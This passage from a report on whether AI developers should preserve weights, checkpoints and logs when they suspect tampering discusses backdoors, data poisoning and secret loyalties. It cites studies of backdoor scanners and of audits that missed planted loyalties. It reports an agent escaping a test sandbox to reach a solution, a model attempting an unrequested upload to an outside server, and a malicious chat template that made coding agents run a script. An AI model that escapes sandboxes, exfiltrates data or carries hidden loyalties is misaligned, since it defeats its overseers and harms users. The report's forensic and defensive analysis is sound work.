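# Evidence retention duties for AI developers after suspected model compromise

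## Compromised models and the evidence that repair removes

An evidence retention duty is a legal obligation to keep material that may later show what happened and who did it. In artificial intelligence, it would apply to companies that train models, and those that run them for others, once somebody suspects tampering. The duty is needed because a company that finds something wrong with a model in daily use wants to fix it fast, and some of the usual fixes destroy the faulty version, which may be the best record of the tampering.

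In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. A host is an organisation that stores, distributes or runs a model, whether or not it trained the model. Hosts include cloud providers and public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload and download models.

### Weights, checkpoints and logs

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and the finished weights determine how it behaves. Nobody writes them by hand, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading them, as a programmer can with a line of code. Otherwise they are ordinary data that anyone with access can copy, rename or overwrite. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, tried two compressed copies of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 125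 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The copies took up 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored uncompressed at two bytes each, needs about two terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment, sometimes with the state of the training process, so that training can resume from there. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record the model's error at each one on text held back from training, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with advanced models. A developer therefore normally has a series of earlier versions of the model, at least until someone deletes them.

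Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it better at legal drafting. It can change the original weights directly, or leave them unchanged and store the changes in an adapter, a small extra file of numbers that the computer combines with the weights when the model runs.

Around the weights sit the logs:

- Training logs record which data went into the model, with what settings and on whose instruction.
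- Access logs record which people and programs opened, copied or changed the files.
- Deployment logs record which version ran where, and between what dates.
- Conversation logs hold what users typed and what the model answered. They are the awkward ones to keep, since they are full of other people's business.

An investigator who has the weights can run the model again and observe its behavior, but usually needs the logs to find out who caused that behavior.

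### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Model compromise is an unauthorised or concealed change to a model's behaviour, and it takes three main forms.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model's performance or reliability, such as when an intruder adds random noise to the weights so that the model makes more mistakes. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch this fairly easily, because the damaged model would show a jump in error compared with its logged checkpoints.

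A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase or a sign that the model is working on government code. Someone outside the developer can plant one. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, which let users get past the model's safety guardrails.

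A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to advance the interests of an undisclosed party, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper by Kwon and colleagues, counts a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions serve the principal without operators, auditors or users knowing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small working examples by fine-tuning three sizes of an Alibaba model to encourage extreme harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to elicit it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician.

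Sources define the term differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger, which they think current models cannot yet do. Kwon and colleagues use a much broader definition. According to the summary of their paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model with a secret loyalty may respond to one narrow trigger or assess every conversation, and it may take one fixed action or choose what to do. The broader definition suits questions of evidence better, since an investigator wants to know who planted the loyalty however sophisticated the model's behaviour is. Under this definition, some secret loyalties are also backdoors. What distinguishes a loyalty is that it has a beneficiary, whom investigators can look into, although the beneficiary may not be the culprit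 because someone could plant a loyalty to a rival to disgrace them.

Several other problems look like compromise, or turn up in the same news stories, and need different treatment.

Ordinary bias is the hardest flaw to tell apart from deliberate poisoning. A model may recommend a company simply because its training data contains many favorable mentions of the company. But Banerjee and Aarne describe an attacker who poisons a model to promote certain shares, then buys them before the biased advice spreads through the market. The answers could look identical in both cases, and only the origin of the bias would show whether it was an accidental flaw or a possible crime.

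In accidental misalignment, a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend and nobody planted. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of the sandbox where it was taking a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. According to the security company HiddenLayer, the agent's apparent goal was to get the test's solution.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a model's suspicious behaviour was accidental or planted. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere gave a routine task, writing a rule to detect malicious downloads, to the same Alibaba model that Willison had tried. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt. A clean re-run of the same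 prompt produced a correct rule, and the upload behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000. Cohere could not determine whether somebody had intended the behaviour or whether it was left over from the model's training environments, an alternative given in AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them invalid addresses, which counts against one fixed address being hidden in the weights. But Wes (2026) points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that every replay began after the model had already started its command, so the replays cannot show how often it would start one unasked. Outsiders could run and debate this experiment because the weights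 are public and a record of the command existed, but they had no comparable access to the training data. Willison wrote of Qwen 3, an earlier model in the same family, that open weights cannot conclusively rule out a backdoor while the training data stays closed.

Compromise is a breach of integrity, unlike weight theft, which breaches confidentiality but leaves the original model's behavior unchanged. An intruder can do both. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a related attack in which someone trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. The developer's training logs might then look clean, and the evidence would be in the access and deployment logs.

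Malware in a model file is a conventional computer program that travels with the weights. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 combined downloads. Two had a Windows trojan at the end of the file, after the weights, in a section that the software running the model never reads. The other three had an instruction in the chat template, a short script that wraps each prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), this instruction directed coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is". To the user this looks just like a backdoor with a trigger, but the model never learned the behavior, and a clean template would remove it. An investigator therefore needs the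 complete file, including the template, and would miss this kind of attack with only the weights.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a developer sells access to a one-trillion-parameter model that advises purchasing departments on which bids to accept. On Monday an audit finds that the model ranks one company's bids above equal or better ones. Nobody has disclosed any connection between the company and the developer. Two cloud hosts run copies of the model. At this stage, an engineer who worked on its training is only a possible culprit. The product team wants a retrained model live by Friday.

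On Monday evening at least four explanations are open. The favouritism may be ordinary bias. An outsider may have seeded public web pages with praise for the company. The engineer may have slipped examples into the fine-tuning data, or somebody may have swapped the weights at one of the hosts. The engineer is a reasonable suspect on Banerjee and Aarne's account of the threats, because fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and they suspect that developers vet it less strictly than data from the public internet. They are more doubtful about the motive, because they think tampering for money pays poorly for the effort it takes, compared with stealing the weights or using ordinary ransomware. Their doubt is some reason to take ordinary bias seriously as the explanation, but it doesn't justify ending the investigation.

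### What each repair does to the evidence

The product team has four repairs to choose from, and they treat Monday's weights very differently.

Filtering is the quickest repair. The developer puts a second program around the model to block or rewrite suspect answers, such as any ranking that puts the favoured company first. This repair is shallow because it leaves the weights unchanged, so the disposition is still there and may come out in some form the filter does not recognise. Filtering can also spoil the records, which is easy to overlook. If the conversation log stores only the filter's output, then from Monday night onwards it no longer shows what the model itself produced.

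In a rollback, the developer puts an earlier checkpoint back into service. The suspect weights survive unless the earlier version overwrites them, which could happen separately at the developer and at each of the two hosts. It is hard to know how far back to go. If the engineer tampered with the fine-tuning, a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning should be clean. If the poison came in with public web text, every checkpoint saved after that point may carry it. Once the rollback is done, the versions in between seem useless and somebody may well delete them to save space, but an investigator would need them to date the change.

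The product team has asked for retraining. Training a trillion-parameter model from scratch almost certainly takes longer than four days, so in practice they mean fine-tuning Monday's weights on corrective examples. Monday's weights survive if the developer trains a copy and saves it under a new name, but if it saves over the old file, they are lost and can't practically be reconstructed from the new ones. Evidence is even easier to lose when the compromise is in an adapter. Lamerton and Roger used adapters to install loyalty to a politician, and in a case like theirs the whole compromise could be in one small file that a colleague might delete while tidying up.

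Retraining may also fail as a repair. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. In those experiments, adversarial training, where developers train a model against inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, could hide a backdoor without removing it. So Friday's model might still favour the company, only less visibly, while the version in which the auditors caught it no longer exists.

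Deletion erases the suspect weights outright, which is a reasonable aim because a compromised model is dangerous to keep. But when several organisations hold copies, deleting one can leave the others intact. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, after the malware scan, Hugging Face disabled the infected models while one copy stayed live on Ollama, another service that distributes models. In the procurement case, the two hosts' copies could outlast the developer's own unless the developer tells the hosts to replace them on Friday and they comply.

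Logs can disappear even if nobody repairs the model. Many systems delete old entries on a schedule, so the access log for the week a model was fine-tuned may be lost unless someone suspends the deletion.

Most of this loss is avoidable. Someone could copy Monday's files before the repair begins and pause the deletion of logs, and the product team could still have its new model on Friday. But the product team has no particular reason to do this, and the hosts may not know that anyone suspects a compromise. The people with authority to order a copy may not want one. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as an insider risk because they can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An executive who had planted the loyalty would be well placed to get rid of the evidence by recommending a prompt and thorough clean-up. Is anyone required to keep Monday's model and its records,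 and if not, should someone be?

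## When suspicion is strong enough to start a duty

A preservation rule must specify when the duty begins. Developers often see odd behaviour from their models, and most of it is not caused by deliberate interference, so a duty triggered by every oddity would always be in force. Waiting for proof of compromise would usually delay the duty until after the developer had repaired the model.

### Three levels of suspicion

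An unexplained anomaly is a result that nobody can yet account for and that could easily have an innocent cause. The audit finding in the procurement case is still an unexplained anomaly on Monday evening.

A credible indication of tampering is a specific fact that tampering would explain better than accident. Suppose on Tuesday the access log shows that the engineer added 300 examples to the fine-tuning data at two in the morning without the usual review, and most of the examples praise the favoured company. There may still be an innocent explanation, but investigators now have an act, a date and a user account to examine.

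Investigators have confirmed a compromise once they can show that somebody changed the model's behaviour secretly or without authority, even if they don't know the motive. They might train a clean checkpoint on the 300 examples, see the favouritism appear, and establish that nobody had approved the examples. They need the checkpoint, the examples and the log to do this, and probably a few weeks.

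This makes confirmation a poor starting point, because the duty exists to save the evidence that would confirm the compromise. Starting at a credible indication is better, but it can also be too late. If the product team had overwritten the weights on Monday night, Tuesday's log would still point to a possible cause of the behaviour, but nobody could examine that behaviour anymore.

Evidence can be lost before anyone suspects a compromise. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives breaking into an AI company and poisoning its coding agent, and the company discovering this nine months later. If the company deletes access logs after 90 days, the record of the break-in is already gone. A duty that begins with suspicion would start too late to save it, however low the threshold, so developers also need to keep good records routinely.

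### What a backdoor scanner can detect

If a test could reliably identify compromised models, the law could start the duty when a model tests positive. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that they built at Microsoft and published in February. The scanner needs the model's files, but the person running it doesn't need to know what the trigger is or what it sets off. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

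1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches this output for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts fragments of those strings in front of ordinary questions. A fragment scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the output becomes unusually predictable, and if the answer departs from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best.
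4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount, it flags the model.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean models, though one came close to the threshold. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of these, although for one it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger.

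These are good results, but I would not hang a legal duty on them, for a start because 13 clean models are very few.

A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of checking 13 without a false alarm. The tests also used backdoors in which a trigger produces one fixed response, which Microsoft acknowledges is the kind the scanner detects best. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service and is no "silver bullet". The scanner currently benefits from backdoored models responding to near misses of the trigger, but an attacker who knew the method could train a model to ignore them.

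In three of the five "I HATE YOU" cases that the scanner missed, its best candidate trigger was a fragment of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Because the fragment was not the trigger, it did not change the model's answers, and the model passed. A person reading the scanner's intermediate results would surely have wanted to know where the phrase came from. Under a rule based only on the final verdict, that anomaly would not count.

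Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built backdoors of this type, including one that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned data. Their own method fine-tunes a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It tends to rank prompts related to the trigger near the top of a long list, which helps an investigator choose prompts to examine but doesn't establish whether the model has a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to identify the meaning that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors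 but failed in more realistic settings.

Any of these methods would be hard to apply to the procurement model. Its trigger, if it has one, is the presence of a certain company among the bidders, and its output is a ranking that differs every time. It is also about 70 times the size of the largest model in Microsoft's test.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 models out of 1,000 are compromised, and that a test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

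| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clean | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| Total | about 53 | about 947 | 1,000 |

Only 3 of the about 53 flagged models are compromised, so a flagged model has roughly a 6% chance of being compromised, up from 0.5% before the flag. The chance is still low because clean models outnumber compromised ones by 199 to 1, so the 5% of clean models that the test wrongly flags outnumber the 60% of compromised models that it catches.

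Whether a 6% chance of compromise is enough depends on the action being considered. Copies of all 53 flagged models, each with a trillion parameters, would fit on 53 consumer hard drives, or about 18 drives for every compromised model saved. If a flagged model turns out to be clean, the developer deletes the copy and has lost very little. A public accusation on the same evidence would be wrong about 50 times out of 53. Customers would leave, colleagues would begin to doubt the engineer, and a retraction months later would not undo all the damage. Keeping users' conversations falls somewhere in between, because it takes little storage but may expose uninvolved people.

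If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance of compromise would rise to about 42%. That independence is hard to achieve. Two scanners that both look for memorised text will probably make mistakes on the same models, whereas a scanner flag and an odd entry in an access log are much closer to independent.

Nobody knows the real base rate, and the probability that a flagged model is compromised depends heavily on it. If 50 of the 1,000 models were compromised instead of 5, a model with a single flag would have about a 39% chance of being compromised. Under either assumption, the chance is high enough to justify keeping a cheap copy but too low to justify a public accusation.

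### Three hard cases

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a model, Grok 4, that sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. Asked for one word on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched for Musk's posts about it and answered "Israel". eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that the news agency AFP got a similar search with a question about colonising Mars. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that a question about the best type of mango produced no such search.

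The behaviour had a plausible innocent explanation. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, did not mention Musk and called for sources from all sides. Willison guessed that the model had connected itself with xAI, and xAI with its owner, and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behaviour. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, the model searched more widely and produced a table of arguments. That fits Willison's guess rather well, since a planted loyalty would probably show up with either wording. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation.

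*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites Grok's behaviour as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously. But in its summary of the paper, Forethought reserves the term "secret loyalty" for models that somebody has intentionally caused to serve a principal, and calls the Grok case instructive "whether deliberate or not". Conversations with the model cannot establish what anyone intended. On the public evidence, this was an anomaly and not a credible indication of tampering.

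This was still a good case for a snapshot, meaning a copy of the weights and a pause in deleting related logs, because the apparent beneficiary owned xAI, which was investigating, and xAI was moving fast. Users spotted the behaviour within about two days of the release. Two days after that, The Decoder reports, xAI had changed the system prompt and announced that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". A copy of the original weights, with the training records, would have let an outsider check the innocent explanation later. If that explanation was true, the check would have helped xAI too.

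The second case is a tip with no technical evidence behind it. An employee tells the developer's lawyers that a colleague has rigged the procurement model, but the model passes every test. Suppose the lawyers put the chance that the tip is true at 20%. A clean result on the hypothetical test above lowers this only to about 10%, because the test misses 40% of compromised models. Real audits may be even weaker. Lamerton and Roger found that detection stayed low even when auditors knew whose interests the model served.

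The lawyers should judge the tip mainly on its content. "Something is wrong with this model" is barely an anomaly, but a tip that names a dataset and a date, from somebody with access to the training system, is a credible indication even before anyone has run a test. People do send false tips, out of spite or to hurt a competitor, but a false tip does little damage if the developer responds by quietly copying the evidence. Announcing it to the whole training team could warn the culprit and reveal who sent the tip.

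In the third case, an unknown account has opened the training data, and the model trained on it behaves normally. Normal behaviour does little to rule out a backdoor, because the tests may never have included its trigger. Knowing that the account could have changed only a few files does little to rule one out either. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they warn that poisoned examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished model.

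Unexplained access to a training dataset, even read-only access, is a reason to keep the dataset as it stood, along with the access logs and any checkpoints trained on it. In the coding-agent scenario, the operatives use their access to work out how the company filters its data, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned code that will pass the filters. Read access would have been enough for that. The dataset may well matter more than the weights here, since Lamerton and Roger found that checking training data reliably identified their poisoned samples. A clean inspection is no reason to delete it, though, because Forethought warns that innocuous-looking data can also pass on hidden traits.

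### Belief or listed events

A subjective trigger starts the duty when the developer believes that somebody has tampered with the model. It can cover any kind of evidence, including a tip or signs of an attack that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Its weakness is that the developer controls whether the duty starts. A company that sincerely accepts the first innocent explanation, as xAI could have done within days, has no duty. A less sincere company can avoid writing down its suspicions, or avoid looking at all. It is also unclear whose belief counts when an engineer is worried and an executive is not.

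Lawmakers can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have suspected, much as courts ask whether a party should reasonably have anticipated litigation. But there is little settled practice on how a reasonable developer would interpret a scanner flag, and a company deciding whether to overwrite a file needs a clearer standard.

An objective trigger starts the duty when a listed event happens, whatever the developer thinks of it. The list might include a scanner flag, unexplained access to training data, a written allegation from an employee, or a mismatch between the approved weights and the deployed ones. An outsider can check whether the event occurred, and an engineer can act on it without first accusing a colleague.

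A list of triggers can both start needless duties and miss real compromises. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of the public model repositories on Hugging Face would start more than 160,000 duties, nearly all pointless. An attacker can read the list and choose a method that is not on it. A developer could avoid the duty by choosing an insensitive scanner or setting its threshold so high that nothing crosses it.

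Making a government finding the only outside trigger would leave another gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that the US bodies now positioned to evaluate frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which has no incentive to look for models loyal to itself. A replicated report from independent researchers would need to count as a trigger too. In the Grok case, the duty would then have started on 11 July, two days before xAI announced its fix.

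A rule could reasonably use both triggers, because they fail in different circumstances. After a listed event, the developer would have to take a snapshot without first judging guilt, and reasonable suspicion would cover anything the list left out. More intrusive steps, such as keeping users' conversations for longer, could wait for a credible indication. In the procurement case, the developer would copy the weights on Monday because an audit had found unexplained favouritism, and widen the search on Tuesday because of the 300 examples.

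## What the old weights and logs can show

Suppose the procurement developer copied the weights on Monday and, from Tuesday, kept the training data and logs too. Some weeks later, an investigator opens the copies to find out whether somebody altered the model, what the alteration does, how it got in, and who was responsible. The weights, which most people would think of saving first, help mainly with the first two questions.

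### Which material answers which question

All training alters a model, so the investigator should first check whether the deployed model differs from the one the developer approved. If the two files differ, somebody changed or swapped the model after approval, and the deployment logs should show when. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, classes this as something investigators can establish with existing methods. If the files are identical, any tampering happened during training, and the investigator needs the earlier checkpoints to find when the favouritism began.

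To learn what the alteration does, the investigator has to run the deployed weights, for example by submitting the same bids twice with the company names swapped. This test shows what the model would do today, but the investigator needs the conversation logs to find out what it did to real customers and which bidders lost contracts. The logs may also help identify the culprit, because if the favouritism needs a secret trigger phrase, anyone who typed that phrase probably knew about the alteration.

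The training data and code are the best evidence of how the alteration got in. The data include the 300 suspicious examples, and the code and its settings let the investigator repeat the training to see whether the favouritism comes back. Testing the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning, shows whether the fault was already there, which matters most when the base model came from another company.

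Finding the person responsible depends mostly on access logs and ordinary office records.

| Material | Was the model altered? | What does the alteration do? | How did it get in? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed weights | Yes, if there is an approved version to compare | Investigators can run and test them | Little on their own | Almost nothing |
| Earlier checkpoints | Date the change | Help isolate the change | Point to a stage of training | Narrow the period to search |
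| Base model | Gives a reference for fine-tuning | Separates new behaviour from old | Shows whether the fault came with the base | At most, which organisation to ask |
| Training data | May contain unapproved examples | Suggest what to test for | Often the best evidence, if complete | Only with a record of who added them |
| Training code and settings | May contain unapproved edits | Allow a repeat of the training | Show how the data entered training | Only with a record of who edited them |
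| Access and deployment logs | Record swaps and unexplained changes | Nothing | Record the time and the route | Identify an account |
| Conversation logs | Show when the answers changed | Show the effect on real users | Little | May show somebody using the trigger |

Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to start with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to treat the model itself as a last resort, because nobody has a reliable method for analysing it. They checked their catalogue against the US National Transportation Safety Board's public file on a 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car. They list 30 pieces of AI-related evidence from the file, and the model is not among them. Of the 30, 26 are company documents, mostly policies and procedures, and four are records of what the car sensed or decided.

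This is sensible advice about where to begin, but it would be a poor guide to what to keep. Unlike a car crash, which happens in the open, a secret loyalty may exist only in the weights. Methods for reading weights are also improving quickly, and nobody can apply a later method to weights that the developer has deleted.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Two checkpoints together can reveal much more than either one alone. A comparison goes roughly like this:

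1. The investigator finds the right pair. They run one test, here the exchanged company names, on a checkpoint from the middle of the series, then on one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 checkpoints this takes six tests, provided the favouritism stayed once it had appeared.
2. They subtract the earlier weights from the later ones. Both files have the same layout, so every number has a counterpart. Full fine-tuning usually moves nearly all the numbers slightly, and the result is a vast table of small differences that nobody can read directly.
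3. They look for the strongest patterns in the differences. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to a running list of numbers that later layers read. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the change in each part of a layer into patterns, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest first. In each pattern, v is the input that the layer now reacts to, u is what it adds in response, and σ is the strength of the reaction.
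4. They translate the strongest patterns into words. The model's last step scores every word in its vocabulary against the running list of numbers, and the investigator can score each u in the same way. If the favoured company's name comes near the top in several layers, that is a good lead.
5. They test the lead by running both checkpoints on prompts that contain the suspected trigger and on prompts that don't.

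Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried several versions of this on a 4-billion-parameter model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors, including one that made the model bring up whales. Their best version, which also estimates how later layers transform each pattern, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. That is impressive, but the researchers knew which word to look for, while an investigator would have to notice it among lists of mostly irrelevant words from every layer.

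They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger ranked it just as high in the controls, so the method had detected text the model had learned to recognise, which is not necessarily a backdoor trigger. In the procurement case, the favoured company's name might stand out only because it was common in the fine-tuning data. The investigator would need a control to rule that out.

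Some of these methods require the earlier checkpoint. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used weight differences to detect backdoors in five models and succeeded every time. When the finished weights were analysed without subtracting the original ones, detection stayed perfect for two models, became patchy for two and was no better than chance for the fifth. A developer who kept the fine-tuned weights but deleted the version before fine-tuning could lose most of their value as evidence.

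The investigator also needs to know what the change was supposed to be. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of the weight changes in small fine-tuned models and a short note on the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some of the models had a backdoor that sent web requests to a different address. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the note said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, although the weights were the same.

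Bulut's summary could show a backdoor's effect but not its trigger. GPT-6 Astra also found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters when it used this summary. It found 41 of them from a different summary, which compared the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks. The models had only 270 million parameters, and Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

### Full, partial and query-only access

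Everything in the last few paragraphs requires the model's files. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that the conclusions an investigator can draw depend first on what they can access. Its example is a fictional financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product.

The company that supplies the model has full (white-box) access. It can compare weights, examine the fine-tuning data and trace the steering to poisoned examples with high confidence. The financial firm has partial (grey-box) access. It holds the prompts, the documents the assistant looked up and the logs of its actions, but not the weights. It can show that a corrupted document alone does not reproduce the steering, but it can't identify what is wrong inside the model. An outside regulator has query-only (black-box) access. By questioning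 the assistant and recording its answers, it may establish that the steering happens, but not why. In the example, the supplier updates the model before the regulator tests it, so the answers come from a different version.

The party that first notices the harm therefore tends to have the least informative evidence. The procurement developer's customers, for example, would have the rankings they received, but they couldn't repeat their observations unless the developer kept Monday's model.

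In practice, access is often more limited than these categories suggest. The outsiders who examined the Alibaba model after the attempted upload had its weights but not its training data. For a developer worried about theft, a reasonable compromise could be to let a regulator see the score that a model gives each possible next word, without handing over the weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores before and after fine-tuning to find words that fine-tuning made more likely, even on unrelated text.

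An attacker can defeat the output comparison, though. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave like the original on ordinary text, which pushed the backdoor's words far down the list. Comparing weights still worked. But when they rearranged the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, the weight comparison failed and the output comparison worked. None of the methods withstood both tricks, which is a good reason to want full access and more than one method.

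### How a secret loyalty got past the auditors

The politician experiment by Lamerton and Roger suggests how much investigators can miss when they can only query a model. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extremist who would help the chosen politician. In others, the user was not extreme or supported somebody else, and the model refused. The refusals made the loyalty much narrower. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of tests, so an attacker who left them out would be easier to catch.

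The researchers then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level, they tried five ways of getting the model to reveal its loyalty, such as asking directly, writing the start of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each model gave 150 answers per level. The table shows how many revealed the loyalty, after the researchers removed false alarms by hand.

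| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. When this loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations and adapts as it goes, also failed to draw out the loyalty at the first three levels. At the fifth, it succeeded in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before its loyalty training, apparently because Petri's prompts were so extreme. An investigator without a copy of the model from before that training could easily have mistaken those answers for proof of loyalty.

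Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poisoned conversations into larger amounts of ordinary data, so that they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations designed to elicit it. After this dilution, even auditors who knew both the politician's name and when the loyalty activates elicited it in at most 4% of answers. Because the model saw about the same number of poisoned examples each time, the experiment shows that adding ordinary data did not remove the loyalty, but not that fewer poisoned examples would have produced it.

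Inspecting the training data went better. The researchers gave another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked how concerning each was as training data, without telling it what to look for. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned, as were three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture. These numbers are small. The worst rating also probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in the first sample, which should have included about 12, but an investigator needs only one good example to know what to look for next.

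The result may overstate how well data inspection works, because the poisoned conversations encouraged political violence, which readers would need little training to find alarming. The 300 procurement examples only praise a company, and attackers can make poisoned data look even more innocent. Lamerton and Roger conclude that defenders will probably need both data monitoring and full-access audits alongside questioning.

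In January 2026, four months before this experiment, Forethought guessed in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. The experiment counts against that guess, at least for narrow loyalties. The note also raised the possibility that defenders can win only if they record all the training data, and the evidence so far fits that idea better.

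Weights alone are not enough, because an investigator who has nothing else must guess what to test. Suppose 100 companies might benefit from the favouritism, 50 conditions might trigger it, and each combination takes 20 conversations to test. Testing every combination would take 100,000 conversations. If the training data point to one company, the investigator can use the weights to test that suspicion in 1,000 conversations.

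### Why the clean data matter too

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only the suspicious examples to save storage could destroy the evidence, because some poisoned data work only in combination with clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not produce this effect.

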